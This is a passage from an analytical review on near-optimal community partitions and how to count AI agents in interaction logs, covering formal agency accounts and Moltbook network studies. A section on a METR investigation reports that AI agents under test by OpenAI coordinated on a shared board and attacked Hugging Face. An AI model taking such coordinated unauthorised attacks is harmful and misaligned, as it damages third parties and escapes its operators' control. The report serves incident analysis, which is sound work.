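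Van Kuppevelt and colleagues score each node by how consistently it is grouped with, or separated from, each of its neighbours across partitions. If two linked nodes are in the same community in a fraction c of the partitions, the link's consistency is 2|c − 0.5|, which is 1 if they are always together or always apart and 0 if they are together half of the time. A node's score is the share of its links with a consistency above some threshold.

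In a small example, 100 runs of Leiden produced five partitions with nearly equal modularity. One node almost always stayed with a particular neighbour, but the two moved together between larger groups. A plain average over the links would miss this movement and make the node look settled.

On the ring, with all 103,682 partitions sampled equally, links inside teams have a consistency of 1 and links between teams have a consistency of 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the 72 instances without outside links score 1 and the other 48 score 0.8. These scores correctly show that disagreement is confined to the links between teams, but not that it can change the number of groups by a factor of two.

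Whether a team counts as stable also depends on the question. Its five members are together in every partition, but the team forms its own group in only 45% of them and is paired with one of its neighbours in the rest. The first figure matters for finding out which instances belong together, while the second is more relevant for counting groups.

### Reporting several partitions

If the good partitions fall into distinct types, the analyst can report one of each. Calatayud, Bernardo-Madrid and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the solution landscape enables more reliable network community detection*, rank the partitions by score and make the best one the centre of the first cluster. They then go down the list, adding each partition to the first cluster whose centre lies within a chosen distance. A partition that is too far from every centre starts a new cluster. The distance between two partitions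 is the average share of nodes that their best-matching groups don't have in common.

They also have a rule for when to stop searching. They hold back some of the partitions, usually 100, and check how many fit into clusters built from the others. If more than 90% fit, further runs of the same algorithm are unlikely to reveal a new type of partition.

Their real-world example is a network of 4,999 mammal species and 10,775 areas of the Earth's surface, with a link wherever a species lives in an area. They ran Infomap, an algorithm that looks for groups in which a random walker would stay for a long time, 1,500 times. With a maximum distance of 0.2, the partitions formed two clusters, with 970 and 530 members. The best partitions in the two clusters had nearly the same score, 10.689 and 10.695 bits, where lower is better. A consensus over all 1,500 partitions would have favoured the larger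 cluster or mixed the two.

The number of clusters depends heavily on the chosen distance. At a distance of 0.025, a sample of just over 900 Infomap partitions formed 188 clusters. When Calatayud and colleagues fitted a block model instead of Infomap, all 1,500 partitions were more than 0.2 apart, so each formed its own cluster.

Kirkley and Newman (2021), in *Representative community divisions of networks*, avoid choosing a distance by treating the sample as a message to be compressed. Because many of the partitions are nearly the same, the message is shorter if it contains a few representatives in full and, for every other partition, only which representative it resembles and how it differs. The best representatives, which they call modes, make the whole message shortest. They add a fixed penalty for each mode, because otherwise the number of modes would grow with the sample size.

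The method was tested on 10,000 partitions per network, sampled from the posterior of a block model. One test network had 99 nodes in three planted groups, two of which had more links to each other than to the third. The method returned two modes, one with three groups and one with two, which an analyst can easily read and explain as ambiguity in the count.

On a ring of eight six-node cliques, Kirkley and Newman's method returned the two ways to pair neighbouring cliques, with about equal weight. They compare this with the pairing that Good and colleagues found with modularity, but on a ring this short, maximizing modularity keeps all eight cliques separate. The pairing must come from the block model they sampled from, so inference doesn't always return the smallest clear groups either. Both pairings have four groups and differ only in which cliques are grouped together.

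An earlier model by Peixoto, also from 2021, describes each mode by a distribution over partitions instead of a single partition, which keeps more information about how much the partitions within a mode vary. In a well-known network of books about politics, where two books are linked if the same people often bought both, Peixoto found 11 modes. Kirkley and Newman found two in the same network, each with four communities. They attribute the difference to how heavily their method penalizes small variations, since many of the 11 modes differed by only a few nodes. The number of modes depends on how different two partitions must be to count as different answers, so neither number is wrong.

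Betzel lists two assumptions behind a single consensus partition: one set of communities can represent the network, and every node has a clear place in it. Reporting several modes drops the first assumption but largely keeps the second within each mode, unless the analyst also reports the variation around that mode, as in Peixoto's model.

### What an ensemble can report about the number of groups

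The full distribution over the number of groups gives the most complete answer. On the ring, with equal weights, 26.5% of the 103,682 partitions have 17 groups, 23.9% have 18 and 18.6% have 16. About 96% have between 15 and 20. An analyst has to record the number of groups in each partition before building the co-assignment matrix, because the matrix doesn't preserve these counts.

Suppose half of a sample consists of the partition into 24 teams, and the other half is split evenly between the two best pairings. Each pair of neighbouring teams is then together in 25% of the sample. In another sample, every partition has six pairs of neighbouring teams, and each of the 24 possible pairs occurs equally often, so each is again together in 25% of the sample. The two matrices are identical, but the first sample contains only partitions with 12 or 24 groups, and the second only partitions with 18.

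The weights in a distribution also need a justification. How often an algorithm returns each partition mostly reflects the algorithm. *Beyond One Solution* (2024) reports that, on a network of organizations collaborating on EU-funded research, Infomap returned four different partitions, one of them in about 85% of runs. Louvain returned 46 on the same network, none in more than 25% of runs. The study attaches confidence intervals to these frequencies, but the intervals only measure how precisely we know what each algorithm tends to return. Posterior probabilities from a block model are a better basis for the weights if the model is reasonable.

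Equal weights are also a problem, because the most frequent number of groups then depends on the tolerance. There are usually many more mediocre partitions than excellent ones, so most near-optimal partitions are close to the lowest quality the tolerance allows. On the ring, the most frequent number is 12 with a tolerance below 0.0003, 15 with a tolerance of 0.001 and 17 with a tolerance of 0.002. An analyst who took 17 from the full sample and then applied a tolerance of 0.001 would find that no partition with 17 groups qualified.

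The mean number of groups can match no good partition, even when there are only two good partitions. Suppose eight instances run on four servers, two to a server, with one instance from each of two projects on every server. Each pair of instances in the same project exchanges 5 messages, each pair on the same server exchanges 9, and no other pairs communicate. Dividing the instances into two groups by project or four groups by server gives a modularity of 0.125. The mean of two and four is three, but the best partition into three groups scores only 0.104. With a tolerance of 0.02, the near-optimal set contains partitions with two and four groups but none with three.

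A range avoids this problem if the analyst doesn't take it to mean that every number inside it is possible, but the range in a sample is usually too narrow. In 150 partitions drawn at random from the 103,682, the number of groups would most often run from 14 to 21, while the full range is 12 to 24. The three partitions at the ends of the full range are the two best and the one that matches the teams. An analyst would most want to see these, but the sample has less than a half percent chance of including any of them.

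It can be more useful to report which pairs are together in all the good partitions and which are always apart. On the ring, teammates are together in every sampled partition, so there can't be more than 24 groups. Teams that aren't neighbours are never together, so twelve instances, one from every second team, are always in different groups, and there must be at least 12 groups. Even a modest sample would probably reveal both limits.

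Such a statement may still fail for a partition that the sample missed. In a small network, an exact solver can check for this by finding the highest score possible when two teammates must be in different groups. On the ring, that score is more than 0.005 below the maximum, so with any tolerance up to 0.005, the two teammates are together in every near-optimal partition, including those that no program has returned.

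## What separates an agent from a densely connected group

On the ring of 120 instances, teammates stay together in every near-optimal partition, so a team is about as clear a community as a network can contain, but it still might not be an agent. Modularity depends only on the links, so a team gets the same score whether its five members carry out a common plan, argue or send each other random text.

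Accounts of agency require more than dense links. One requirement is persistence. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) contrasts the modules that network scientists usually find in static data with individuals, which also need a history and some way of staying stable. Another requirement is control from within, meaning that what a thing does next depends on its own state and not only on its surroundings. A third is a response to reasons or incentives. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

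Three formal accounts turn some of these requirements into calculations or tests. One of them, integrated information theory, is a theory of consciousness, not agency. This section includes it because it has the most explicit rule for choosing between overlapping candidates.

### How well a system predicts its own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, divide a set of measured variables into a system S and its environment E. A system is an individual to the degree that it carries information from its past into its future. They measure this with three quantities:

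A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given that we already know". A* is how well the system's present state predicts its next one. A is how much the system's state adds to that prediction if we already know the environment, and nC is how much the environment adds if we already know the system's state.

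Suppose a controller holds one bit, 0 or 1, and a worker copies it at every step. If the controller picks a new bit at random each time, the worker's present state doesn't help predict its next one, so its A* is 0 and its nC is 1 bit. If the controller picks a bit once and keeps it forever, the worker's A* rises to 1 bit, because its next state will equal its present one. Its A is still 0, because the worker's state adds no information for anyone who already knows the controller's bit, so the worker is an individual by A* but not by A.

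With the random bit, neither the controller nor the worker predicts its own future, but the two together have an A* of 1 bit because the controller's present bit determines the worker's next one. If four workers copy the same controller, the controller and any one or more of the workers still have an A* of exactly 1 bit, so 15 candidates tie on A*, and they also tie on A and nC. With k workers, 2ᵏ − 1 candidates tie, so the number of exact ties can grow exponentially. This depends on the workers being perfect copies of one another, and real systems may have far fewer ties.

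Krakauer and colleagues proved that adding variables to the system can't lower A* or A, so the whole ring would always score at least as high as any team in it. They conclude that precise boundaries require an added penalty on size, and the answer then depends on that penalty, much as modularity depends on the resolution parameter. Even a penalty doesn't always produce a single best candidate. In the example, a small penalty leaves four candidates tied, each consisting of the controller and one worker.

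The 2014 paper proposes enlarging the system until it stops getting better at predicting its own future. Krakauer and colleagues correctly argue that adding the limbs of a second organism is unlikely to improve our prediction of the first, but A* measures how well the enlarged system predicts all of itself, including the added limbs. Two unrelated systems that each store one bit have a combined A* of 2 bits, so the procedure would merge them if it used A* alone. Krakauer and colleagues also suggest checking that nC falls, which would prevent the merger.

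A later application, *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, states a stricter rule: an individual predicts its future better than any of its parts does, and any addition makes the prediction worse. Applying this rule directly to A* would rule out everything except the whole system, because an addition can never lower A*. The rule therefore only works with a measure that can fall when something is added.

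According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways to choose a system and its environment. If each of the 120 instances is one variable, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁶ candidates. Each candidate has its own score, whereas modularity gives one score to a division of the whole network. Krakauer and colleagues accept nested individuals, such as cells within an organism, and say that they aren't looking for an optimal partition. An analyst could count both a team and each of its members as individuals, so the theory gives no count until someone decides which candidates to include.

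The scores can also change over time. *Community First Theory* applies related measures to *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, as its cells divide. In the early phase, 97% of cells were strongly coupled to the others. By the middle phase, 27% had become informationally closed, meaning that the other cells no longer helped to predict what these cells would do. Coupling partly returned before the next division. This fits the argument in *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) that the boundary between an agent and its environment can form gradually and that a theory shouldn't take it as given.

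### Whether behaviour would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability.

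Going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of reaching the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gives it 30%. The mouse is an agent because it will start going left if experimenters usually put the cheese there and it has a chance to learn this. It will also switch if the ice changes so that it usually slides the wrong way.

In a further experiment, the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The procedure links each decision to the outcomes it responds to for their own sake, then counts each connected set of decisions and outcomes as one agent.

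Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct agents under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must always choose optimally, and experimenters must be able to change how each variable depends on the others in ways the agents can learn about.

A policy either changes or it doesn't, so there is no score to maximize and no near-optimal set. Ties can occur between policies instead. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, both choices are equally good, and a mouse that switched for no reason would seem to be responding to something. One assumption rules this out by giving every agent a fixed order of preference among equally good policies. The proof also assumes that the results of all experiments are known exactly. With a limited number of trials, a weak response could look like no response, and two researchers might identify different agents. Kenton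 and colleagues work through their examples on paper and don't test how often this would happen.

The answer also depends on which variables the researcher includes. In one example, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" chooses actions based on those predictions, a common design in reinforcement learning. With all the variables included, the procedure finds two agents, because the critic tries to predict accurately and the actor tries to follow the critic. In a coarser model that leaves out the critic, it finds one agent, which seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both as accurate descriptions of the same system.

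Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history we include. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because they stop adapting when training ends. A running instance of a language model usually has fixed weights, so whether it is an agent may depend on whether we count changes in its context as changes in its policy.

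The procedure wrongly merges a human and a robot into one agent when they share a goal, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If each team on the ring had its own goal, the procedure would likewise merge each team's members and return 24 agents, and if all 120 instances worked towards the same goal, it would return one agent.

### Admitting only the highest value

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from properties that its proponents consider true of every experience and derives requirements for a physical system that supports an experience, which they call a complex. One requirement, exclusion, is that a complex must be a definite set of units. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) implements exclusion by giving every candidate set a value, φₛ, and keeping only the set with the highest value among those that overlap.

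To find φₛ, a program cuts some of the connections inside the candidate, replaces the missing inputs with random ones, and measures how much less the present state determines the next one. If p is the probability of the next state that the intact system specifies, and q is its probability after the cut, the loss is

φₑ = p × log₂(p/q)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, for example, the loss is 0.8 bits. The program makes a similar calculation for the previous state and takes the smaller of the two losses. It repeats this for every possible cut and looks for the cut with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss that such a cut could cause. The loss at that cut is φₛ.

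Marshall and colleagues apply this to eight units, which form 255 candidate sets. A single unit with a strong connection to itself has the highest value, 0.49. The next complex is a cluster of five units, with a value of 0.12, and the last is a pair, with 0.06. Many other candidates have positive values, but exclusion rules them out because they overlap a candidate with a higher value. Adding any of the other three units to the cluster of five lowers its value, because the new unit's connections to the cluster are weak and easy to cut.

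The resulting complexes never overlap, so a team and one of its members could never both be complexes. According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), the complexes also cover all the units, so they form a partition. They don't overlap because IIT's proponents added an exclusion requirement. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) recounts that versions before IIT 3.0 had no such requirement, and complexes could overlap or contain one another.

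If overlapping candidates tie exactly for the highest value, none of them becomes a complex. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) then selects the next best candidate that is unique. But if one candidate's value is higher than the others' by any margin, it becomes a complex, so the theory has no counterpart to a near-optimal set.

This can make the number of complexes very sensitive to small differences in φₛ. Suppose 24 units form a ring, where pairs of neighbours have the highest φₛ and single units the next highest. If all 24 pairs tie exactly, they exclude one another, and the 24 single units become the complexes. If the pairs differ by a trillionth of a bit, the highest pair becomes a complex, the pairs that overlap it drop out, and the process repeats with the rest. This leaves 8 to 12 pairs and the remaining single units, for a total of 12 to 16 complexes, depending on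 which pairs have the higher values. The values are invented, but the rule would produce these results in any system that had them.

### What is proved about ties

The table compares the three accounts.

| | Krakauer and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores candidates? | Yes, in bits | No, tests for adaptation | Yes, by φₛ |
| Can near-ties occur? | Yes, and exact ties too | Not with exact data | Yes, but the highest value wins |
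| Permits several answers? | Yes, including nested ones | One for each choice of variables | No |
| Proved | A* and A never fall as the system grows | The agents are correct under five assumptions | Infinitely many systems can meet all the requirements |
| Shown in examples | How the measures vary for two coupled units | One system modelled as two agents or one | Eight units forming three complexes |
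| Not tested in these works | How many near-ties real systems have | How many answers fit limited data | How many near-ties real systems have |

The proof in the last column comes from *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026). It covers systems with arbitrarily large integrated information but does not address how close competing systems come to them.

The argument that modularity has exponentially many near-optimal partitions doesn't apply to any of these accounts. It depends on each merger lowering the score less as the number of groups grows, which happens because modularity adds up contributions from every group. A* and A have no penalty for mergers. φₛ is calculated for one candidate at a time, and a candidate made of two loosely connected groups can score far below either of them. Kenton and colleagues' test has no score. The controller with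 k identical workers does have exponentially many tied candidates under the first account, but for a different reason, and a general result would need a separate proof.

### Four cases where communities and agents come apart

Suppose a team of five buyers negotiates with a team of five sellers, and all ten instances exchange messages equally often. Modularity is highest when all ten are in one group, because splitting them reduces the number of links within groups by more than it reduces the number expected by chance. A* doesn't separate the teams either, since the ten together always score at least as high as each team alone.

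Kenton and colleagues' test can separate the buyers from the sellers. If experimenters reward the buyers for a high price, the buyers will behave differently. The sellers may then react to the buyers, but the procedure holds the buyers' policy fixed when it tests the sellers, so this reaction doesn't count. If each side has its own goal, the result is two agents. But the researcher has to record what each side gains. If the model includes only the price, both sides respond to the same variable, and the procedure counts them as one agent, even though the sellers want the price to rise and the buyers want it to fall.

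Suppose a controller exchanges one message with each of four workers, and each worker exchanges 50 with its own client and none with the other workers. The partition with the highest modularity, 0.735, groups each worker with its client and adds the controller to any one of these pairs. Maximizing modularity therefore separates the controller from three of the four workers, even if a single message from the controller decides everything they do.

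In Kenton and colleagues' account, the number of agents depends on why the workers obey. If they follow a fixed script and would never adapt, only the controller is an agent. If each worker aims to carry out its instructions, like the actor in the earlier example, there are five agents. If all five adapt their behaviour to raise the same profit, the procedure merges them into one. The clients could also be agents, depending on their goals. The number of messages on each link is the same in all these cases.

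Two instances of the same model may respond identically to the same situation without exchanging a message. Modularity gives no reason to group them, since there are no links between them. But if both permanently hold the same bit, each copy scores 0 on the measure A, because the other copy is part of its environment and already reveals the bit. The pair scores 1 bit. A group can therefore score higher than its members even when they have no influence on each other.

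φₛ avoids this mistake because it relies on interventions. Cutting the connections between two copies that have none changes nothing, so the pair has a value of zero. In Kenton and colleagues' account, the copies are separate agents if they have separate goals, but one agent if they both work towards the same outcome. A researcher could also treat the choice of the model's weights as the decision, as with the designers of the thermostat. There would then be one decision behind all the copies, however many are running.

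An instance that belongs to two teams has to be assigned to one or the other in any partition, like the couriers added to the ring earlier. Krakauer and colleagues' measures score each candidate separately, so both teams can include the instance. Under IIT, at most one of the teams can include it, and if the two tie exactly for the highest value, neither becomes a complex.

In Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the result depends on the instance's decisions. If the instance makes a single choice that affects both teams and cares about both outcomes, that choice connects everyone, and the procedure merges the two teams into one agent. If it makes a separate choice for each team and considers only that team's outcome, the procedure finds two agents, each including one of the instance's decisions. The boundary between these agents runs through the instance. Even a method that allows overlapping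 communities can't represent this, because its smallest unit is the whole instance.

### What the comparison preserves

Some features of community detection carry over to counting agents. Both problems involve far too many possible boundaries to examine one by one, and the result depends on what the researcher treats as a unit. A system can also have real structure at several levels, as with teams inside departments.

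The comparison leaves out the direction, timing and content of messages, at least when the graph contains only links between pairs. It also leaves out what would have happened under other conditions, which a more detailed log could not supply. Krakauer and colleagues' measures can use records of how each instance's state changed over time, but the other two accounts are defined in terms of interventions. Kenton and colleagues leave for future work the question of when observations alone would be enough to discover agents.

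Communities can still help an analyst decide what to test first. An analyst who suspects that each of the 24 teams is an agent could change what one team gains from its work, hold the other teams' policies fixed, and see whose behaviour changes. If only some members of the team respond, or if instances elsewhere on the ring do, the agent's boundary probably differs from the team's. This test requires access to the running system, because the log records only how the instances behaved under the original incentives.

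## What has been counted in logs of interacting AI agents

Published counts of AI agents range from about 1,200 in the investigation of a security incident to 2.6 million on a social network. In each count, an agent is a unit that already has a label in the records, such as an account or a run of a program. None of the counts uses a formal definition of agency like those of Krakauer, Kenton and their colleagues.

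### Accounts, sessions and other units

An operator is the person or company that runs a system. A model is a set of trained weights, and an instance is a running copy of a model. A session is a continuous period of activity. A process is a running program, and an account is a name with credentials for logging in to a service.

If one company runs all 120 instances on the ring using the same model, there is one operator, one model and 120 instances. The number of accounts is one if all the instances share a login, 24 if each team has its own, and 120 if each instance does. If the company restarts every instance each morning, a week's log contains 840 sessions. The number of processes could be above or below 120, because one program can serve many instances and one instance can start several programs.

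All these counts can be correct at the same time, and none requires an algorithm. Someone assigning responsibility needs the number of operators, while someone planning server capacity needs the number of instances or processes. Outsiders often have to count accounts because they can't see any other unit.

### Registered agents and human owners on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. It is intended for AI agents, which post and comment in topic forums called submolts while humans watch. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) cites the site's own figure of more than 1.5 million registered agents by 2 February. Ten days later the figure was over 2.6 million, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

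At the end of January, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* supports the number of registrations, since the database contained about 1.5 million login keys for agents. But the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, and a person could post as an "agent" without using any AI.

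The number of owners is a count of accounts, so a person with two owner accounts would count twice. Each agent's record included a token for claiming ownership, so some agents may never have had an owner. In that case, the average owner had fewer than 88 agents.

The figure of 17,000 owners is probably compatible with CTech's *Wiz finds major flaw in Moltbook*, which mentions the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners. Wiz found more than 35,000 email addresses in total, as Fortune (2026) also reports, but 29,631 of them came from people who had signed up for another product. That leaves roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for the owners, most of whom apparently had no email address in the database. Both articles rely on Wiz, so they don't independently confirm the figure of 17,000.

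Far fewer agents were active than had registered. Price and colleagues found 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented by 8 February, about 1% of the registrations the site had reported six days earlier. Of those accounts, 46% had posted or commented only once, and 23.6% had at least 24 hours between their first and last actions. An analyst who required an agent to persist for at least one day would therefore count about 3,560.

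### Four network studies of the same site

Several groups turned Moltbook's posts and comments into networks and looked for communities. Hou and Ji downloaded their data on 2 February (*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, 2026). Li and colleagues used a public dataset that ends on 4 February, and Price and colleagues collected data until 8 February. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues had a much smaller sample (*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, 2026). The table lists their main results, with one row for each of the two networks that Price and colleagues built.

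| Study | Data | Nodes | Links | Method | Modularity | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Ji | Posts up to 2 February | 17,417 accounts | Comments and replies | Greedy modularity | Higher than in the null model | "A small number" of large ones |
| Li and colleagues | Posts up to 4 February | 22,021 accounts | Comments and replies | Label propagation | – | 18 |
| | | | | Greedy modularity | – | 109 |
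| Price and colleagues | Posts up to 8 February | 9,999 accounts | Posting in the same submolt | Louvain, γ = 2 | 0.653 | 79 |
| | | 14,067 accounts | Comments on posts | Louvain, γ = 2 | 0.299 | 56 |
| Ting and colleagues | 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments | About 380 accounts | Comments | – | 0.352 | – |

Only Hou and Ji compared their communities with a null model. They randomly rewired the network while keeping the number of links that each account made and received, and the real network had much higher modularity than the rewired ones. As on the ring, this is good evidence that the links aren't random, but it can't show which number of communities is right. None of the four studies reports repeated runs or a near-optimal set.

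The modularity of 0.352 that Ting and colleagues found needs to be compared with a null model. They report an average of 4.164 links per account and a density (the share of possible links that exist) of 0.011, which together imply about 380 accounts. A rule of thumb puts the modularity of a random network at one divided by the square root of the average number of links. That gives about 0.49 here, or about 0.35 if the average includes only the links each account made and not those it received. Either way, chance alone might produce a modularity as high as 0.352. This doesn't rule out communities, because a randomly rewired network in which each account kept its number of links could score lower than the rule suggests.

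The same network also shows how much a count can depend on the direction of the links. It has five separate pieces if we ignore direction, but 366, almost as many as there are accounts, if we require that all accounts in a piece can reach one another by following comments from commenter to recipient.

Li and colleagues found 18 communities with label propagation, in which each account repeatedly adopts the label most common among its neighbours. They found 109 with greedy modularity, which keeps merging groups as long as the modularity score rises, although their methods section names a third method, Louvain. They interpret the two results as levels of a hierarchy, which would be true only if each of the 109 communities lay mostly inside one of the 18. The two counts alone can't establish that, and the methods may simply disagree.

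Price and colleagues obtained five different numbers of communities from one set of data. Besides the 79 and 56 in the table, they found 99 communities among 804 accounts when they left out submolts with more than 100 members. They found five among the 100 best-connected accounts. When they treated the 40 largest submolts as nodes and linked those that shared a poster, they found three. The analyses also used different algorithms and values of γ, so the choice of network does not explain all of the variation.

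For the two main networks, they chose γ = 2 because γ = 1 gave a few very large communities, and they thought smaller ones better reflected the variety of submolts. Their expectations therefore helped determine the count. They recommend that future work test other values of γ.

The figure of 79 also leaves out 192 accounts that had no links after Price and colleagues removed the weakest 90% of links. An AI system that shares a forum with nobody else could still be an agent, and counting each of these accounts as a group would bring the total to 271.

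Some of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from incomplete data. Price and colleagues report collecting all posts up to 8 February, a total of 20,040. Li and colleagues used a dataset that ends four days earlier but contains 122,438 posts. Price and colleagues acknowledge that the site's interface may have missed posts at busy times, and that it returned at most 100 comments per post. Missing posts would also explain why Hou and Ji found more accounts in six days than Price and colleagues did in twelve.

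### What the communities represent

In all four studies, an account is an agent by assumption. Price and colleagues explicitly define an agent as any account that can post, comment or vote. The number of agents was therefore fixed before anyone ran a community detection algorithm, and the communities are groups of agents. Li and colleagues describe theirs as groups with shared interests or functions, and Ting and colleagues write of "tribes or clusters".

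In the network based on shared submolts, all accounts that post in the same submolt are linked to each other, so each submolt forms a clique. Since 88% of accounts posted in only one submolt, the communities that the algorithm finds may largely be the submolts themselves, with some of them merged.

One community is more relevant to the question of how many agents there are. It consists of 14 accounts that promote the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. A single operator could run all 14, but Price and colleagues don't claim this because public posts don't show who runs an account. Fourteen separate enthusiasts posting in the same few submolts would have produced the same links.

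No published study appears to both use community detection to count the AI agents in a log and report the set of near-optimal partitions. The Moltbook studies don't use community detection to count agents, and they don't measure how well two partitions of the same network agree.

Research on other networks sometimes measures how closely partitions agree. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) compares Louvain and Leiden on a co-authorship network of 96,414 authors. Both algorithms reached a modularity of 0.953, with 11,289 and 11,294 communities, and the adjusted Rand index between the two partitions was 0.764. The study calls the partitions practically identical, which is accurate for the number of communities but overstates how closely their membership matches. The comparison is also a weak test because both algorithms maximize the same score.

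### The count in METR's investigation

Investigators with inside access can choose a better unit to count than the account. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

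Here, an agent is one run of a model on one assigned task, so two runs of the same model on the same task count as two agents. An agent in this sense is close to an instance in the ring example. The investigators had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, each covering a single run. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents were in separate sandboxes, which are closed computing environments.

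Counting other units would give very different numbers for the same incident. There was one operator, OpenAI, and there were probably two models, since about 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, most of which never used the board. The figure of 1,200 is a count of participants, and Wijk and colleagues give it as approximate because their records don't include all of the activity.

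Counting the names on the board would have been less reliable. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project, and only later learned that it was an agent's name. Two agents had names beginning with "PHASEONE". They had the same task, and the first passed its work on to the second, which had a larger budget. By METR's unit, the run, they were two agents. Someone who cared more about the continuity of the work could argue that they were one.

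To apply community detection to this log, one would first have to define a link. If every participant could read every message, one could link all 1,200 agents to one another, which would give 719,400 links, and the partition with the highest modularity would put every agent in a single group. If only messages addressed to a particular agent created links, the result could be very different. METR did not have to define links because its records already identified the runs.

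### Detecting fake accounts by their links

Security researchers have long tried to find out whether many accounts belong to the same person. In a Sybil attack, someone creates many fake identities to gain influence. *MoltGraph* (2026) provides a dataset of 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days, intended to help detect agents that act in coordination. In each of three versions of the network, 97% to 99% of the nodes are in one connected piece, so coordinated accounts don't simply separate from the rest.

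Several defences against Sybil attacks use only the links between accounts. They assume that an attacker can easily create accounts but will struggle to persuade genuine users to accept links from them. Fake accounts may therefore have many links to one another, but they should have few to genuine accounts.

In 2010, Viswanath, Post and colleagues examined four of these defences in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*. Each starts from an account known to be genuine and can be treated as ranking the others by how well they connect to it. Although the algorithms looked very different, all four ranked accounts in the starting account's community above accounts outside it. An ordinary community detection algorithm worked about as well. Viswanath and colleagues concluded that the defences were a form of community detection.

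They also showed that such defences do worse in networks with clear communities. Genuine users outside the trusted account's community have few links to that account, so they look much like fakes. Attackers can weaken the defences further by concentrating their links on accounts near the trusted one.

The ring would be a very difficult case for a defence that looks for the lowest-conductance group around one trusted instance. Conductance is the share of a group's link ends that belong to links leaving the group. A single team has a conductance of 2/22, or 9.1%, and two neighbouring teams have 4.5%. The value keeps falling until the group contains twelve teams, half of the ring, where it reaches 0.8%. The defence would accept 60 instances as genuine and reject the other 60, although all the teams are alike. Twelve equally good groups contain the trusted instance, so the defence would need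 an arbitrary rule to choose between them.

These defences assume that fake accounts can form only a few links to genuine ones, which is doubtful on Moltbook. A comment creates a link without the other account's consent, and Price and colleagues found that only about 1% of links between commenters and authors ran in both directions. Fake accounts could therefore form any number of links to genuine ones. Even a defence that perfectly separated fake accounts from genuine ones would not show whether the fake accounts belonged to one operator or to fifty.

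### How processing the log changes the count

The best partition of the ring has twelve groups when each instance is a node and any contact counts as a link. That number changes if the analyst prepares the same log differently.

Suppose all the instances restart at noon, and each contacts the same instances before and after. If each session is a node, the network has 240 nodes and forms two separate rings, one for the morning and one for the afternoon. The best partition has 24 groups, which happens to be the number of teams, but each group contains the morning or afternoon sessions of two neighbouring teams. An analyst who expected 24 teams could easily take the matching count as confirmation.

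If each team shares an account and accounts are the nodes, the network has only 24 nodes, and messages within a team go from an account to itself. Hou and Ji leave such messages out. An analyst who did the same would have a ring with one link between each account and the next. The best partition of that ring has five groups, four with five accounts and one with four, and there are 24 equally good ways to place them.

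The number of groups also depends on the time window. Suppose each link between teams is a single message sent during the week. A log that ends before the first of these messages shows 24 unconnected teams, and the best partition keeps them apart. As more of the messages are logged, the best partition merges neighbouring teams, until it has twelve groups at the end of the week. On Moltbook, even the number of nodes varied with the window. The comment network that Price and colleagues built has 5,780 accounts for 2 February and 1,738 for 3 February.

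In the ring, the best partition depends on the link weights. If each link between teams has a weight of 1 and each link between teammates has a weight of w, merging two neighbouring teams raises modularity only if w is below 1.1. The best partition therefore has twelve groups when the weights are equal, but 24 when teammates exchange 20% more messages with each other than linked instances from neighbouring teams do.

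Price and colleagues faced a harder choice of weights, because one submolt, "general", dominated the site. They considered three ways to weight the link between two accounts that post in the same submolt. The first gives every shared submolt a weight of 1. The second divides this by the number of other posters in the submolt, so a link from a submolt with five posters is about 1,250 times as strong as a link from one with 5,000. The third divides it by the number of pairs of posters, which raises that ratio to about 1.25 million. They chose the second. They compared the distribution of weights under the three schemes, but not the number of communities.

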